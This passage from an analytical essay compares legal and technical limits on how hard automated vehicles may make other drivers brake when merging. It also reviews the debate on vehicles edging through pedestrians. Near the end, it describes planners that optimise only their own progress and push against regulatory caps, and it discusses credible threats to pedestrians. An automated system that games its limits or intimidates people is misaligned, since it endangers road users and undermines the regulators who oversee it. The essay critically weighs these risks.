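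The standard leaves the choice of numbers to its users. IEEE (2024) has published separate guidance, IEEE 3321, on choosing and checking them, and Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to express the behaviour of other road users as numerical bounds. None of the seven scenarios in the 2022 overview is a merge, so a developer has to build one from simpler situations, such as driving beside another vehicle and driving between two others.

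IEEE's working group states that the standard also does not cover errors in prediction and perception. A planner could therefore use a sensible maximum reaction time and still wrongly forecast that 91% of drivers will let it out of a side road.

### A cap on induced braking

UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment, limits how hard a car may make another driver brake when it changes lanes automatically at its own driver's request. The system must not start the manoeuvre if a vehicle approaching in the new lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind the lane-changing car. The calculation gives the approaching driver 0.4 s to react, starting when the lane-changing car's front wheel touches the line.

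The smallest permitted gap is

gap = 0.4 × closing speed + (closing speed)²/(2 × 3) + 1 × ego vehicle's speed.

For the merge, this gives 3.2 + 10.7 + 17 = 31 m, three times the actual gap of 10 m. No amount of braking could satisfy the rule at that distance, because the follower travels more than 10 m in one second.

A reaction time of 0.4 s is short for a person, but the required spacing compensates. At 31 m, a follower who takes a full second to react can avoid contact by braking at 1.4 m/s². If they brake at 10 m/s², they can look away for almost 3.5 s, compared with 0.85 s in the original merge. The formula also requires less space if the ego vehicle matches the speed of traffic more closely before moving over. If it first speeds up to 22 m/s, it needs only 25 m.

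### What the law requires

The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) defines giving way in similar terms but without a number. A driver who must give way must not continue if doing so might compel other drivers to "change the direction or speed of their vehicle abruptly". Countries that have joined must make their own traffic rules conform to it in substance. Britain has been bound by it since March 2019, according to the UK government (2021).

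The word "might" in the definition means that a driver can breach the duty even if the follower does not need to brake. "Abruptly" permits gentle interference, so a merge that requires 1.2 m/s² of braking probably complies and one that requires 16 m/s² does not. The Highway Code's advice on changing lanes is stricter and tells drivers not to make others change speed at all.

The definition refers only to drivers of other vehicles, and the convention has separate rules for pedestrians. Where no signals or officials control a marked crossing, drivers must approach it slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians, and stop if necessary to let them cross. Drivers must also take extra care around vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, children, elderly people and disabled people. The convention also tells all road users to avoid obstructing traffic, which is a reason not to make a car wait needlessly.

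**UN rules for automated driving.** In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The UN circulated it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

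According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. One general duty in the draft is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but a forced merge complies with that wording whenever the driver behind brakes in time.

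Another provision, in the draft of No. 185, concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. It could cover both a car that forces its way in and one that blocks a lane. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance clarifying that the provision allows normal interaction, such as joining from a slip road, even though others have to adapt their speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). This is sensible, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary gives no figure for when an adaptation becomes unreasonable. The working group could still add one, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group plans at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

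The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) require the driving system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates. National rules on giving way therefore apply to the software as well as to human drivers.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers* reports that the Law Commissions had recommended such an Act, which would make the company behind the system, rather than the person in the car, answerable for how it drives.

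A careful and competent driver sometimes counts on others to let them in, so the standard allows ordinary reliance on yielding. It should rule out forced merges. But both aims concern safety, so a policy could meet both and still delay thousands of people, as long as it did not endanger them.

In the United States, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published a *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft global technical regulation. If adopted unchanged, that draft would not limit how hard a merging vehicle may make others brake. NHTSA can also investigate conduct after complaints, as it did with Tesla.

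State law governs most day-to-day driving. California's Vehicle Code forbids moving left or right until the driver can do so with reasonable safety. From July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. An officer would have to see an unsafe merge, though, or someone would have to report it. California can also restrict a company's permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

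### Edging through pedestrians

Traffic rules give little help when pedestrians block a vehicle that has priority. In 2018, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales asked about vehicles "edging through" pedestrians, which carries some risk for anyone who doesn't move. The background to their question included reports of people running in front of vehicles. In one trial, pedestrians deliberately obstructed driverless minibuses once every three hours.

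Of the 125 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 strongly opposed the idea and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions, according to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis. Opponents were especially worried about disabled people, because a blind person may not know which way the car is going and a wheelchair user may be unable to move aside quickly. Others objected to giving a machine's progress the same weight as a person's safety. John Parkin, a transport professor, wrote that vehicles in cities "should be subservient to the needs of people".

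The strongest support came from Charles Fox, co-author of the experiment in which pedestrians played chicken with a slow vehicle. Fox argued that a car that people know to be completely safe will make no progress, so it needs a credible threat, which it would very rarely carry out. The driving-software company Wayve expected that cars would need to edge forward in most city centres.

Fox's argument does not show that anyone has to face injury. Fox says the threat can be any unpleasant consequence, and the later experiment suggested that people also dislike having a vehicle too close. A car creeping at 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 5 m/s², stops within 13 cm, so it can move towards a crowd and still stop before touching anyone. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, made the same distinction in its response, between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately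 allowing contact.

A car that always stops will sometimes be held up by a person who knows this and stays put. That seems acceptable, since the alternative is to injure someone for standing in the road. Edging forward can still do harm even if the car is certain to stop, because it may frighten a person who cannot see or hear the car, and it is pointless to urge someone to move who cannot. The Freight Transport Association would have allowed edging only among people who are already moving. That condition would keep the car back from a group gathered round a casualty, and probably from many people who are unable to step aside. The Vienna Convention forbids cutting through processions and supervised lines of schoolchildren.

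Respondents also suggested audible warnings, routes that avoid crowds and handing control to a person in the vehicle. Several wanted to make obstructing an automated vehicle an offence. Britain has never had jaywalking laws, and in 2018 the commissions had written that restricting pedestrians to make up for the vehicles' shortcomings did not then appear justified.

### What each limit catches, and what caution costs

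The limits differ greatly in the gap they require for a merge. The table gives the chance that the next follower is far enough away at a random moment, if cars in the main lane pass independently, one every 3 s on average. It uses the RSS safe distance as the gap a car must leave when it cuts in.

| Limit | Smallest gap on entry | Chance that the next follower is far enough away |
|---|---:|---:|
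| Follower can just avoid contact by braking at 10 m/s² at once | 3.2 m | 96% |
| Ego vehicle can escape by accelerating at 2 m/s² | 16 m | 81% |
| UN Regulation No. 79 | 31 m | 66% |
| RSS with a half-second reaction and 6 m/s² of braking | 51 m | 51% |
| RSS with a one-second reaction and 4 m/s² of braking | 99 m | 27% |

A strict limit can also make a merge harder later. If the ego vehicle keeps refusing gaps and stops at the end of the slip road, it needs a gap of 114 m under the formula in Regulation No. 79 to set off in front of a follower doing 25 m/s. The chance of finding such a gap is about 22%, a third of what it was while the vehicle was still moving. The formula overstates the problem because it ignores the vehicle's acceleration after it enters, but the earlier caution would still delay drivers queuing behind.

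| Limit | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Braking cap | Merges that need hard braking | Delay, frequent gentle braking, needless stops and pressure on pedestrians |
| Limit on assumptions | Plans that need an unusually alert or quick driver | Costs to drivers who react as assumed |
| General duty of care | Any unreasonable behaviour, in principle | Whatever nobody reports or can prove |

A braking cap is the easiest of these to check, because a tester can calculate it from speeds and distances without knowing how the software works. It suits merging but does not help a pedestrian who waits at a crossing while one car after another drives past. Limits on assumptions cover more situations, but an inspector has to look inside the software or infer the assumptions from many tests. A general duty adapts best to unusual cases, such as a crowd round a casualty, but it gives engineers the least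 guidance, and companies may interpret it in their own favour. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, warned the Law Commissions that manufacturers might compete by "cutting in more aggressively to save time".

The same organisation predicted that if the law let automated cars exceed the speed limit by a small tolerance, the tolerance would become the new limit. Braking caps share this weakness, because a planner that optimises only its own progress will use whatever the cap allows. A fleet could then make following vehicles brake at just under 3 m/s² thousands of times a day. A courtesy term would reward the planner for leaving more room than the minimum.
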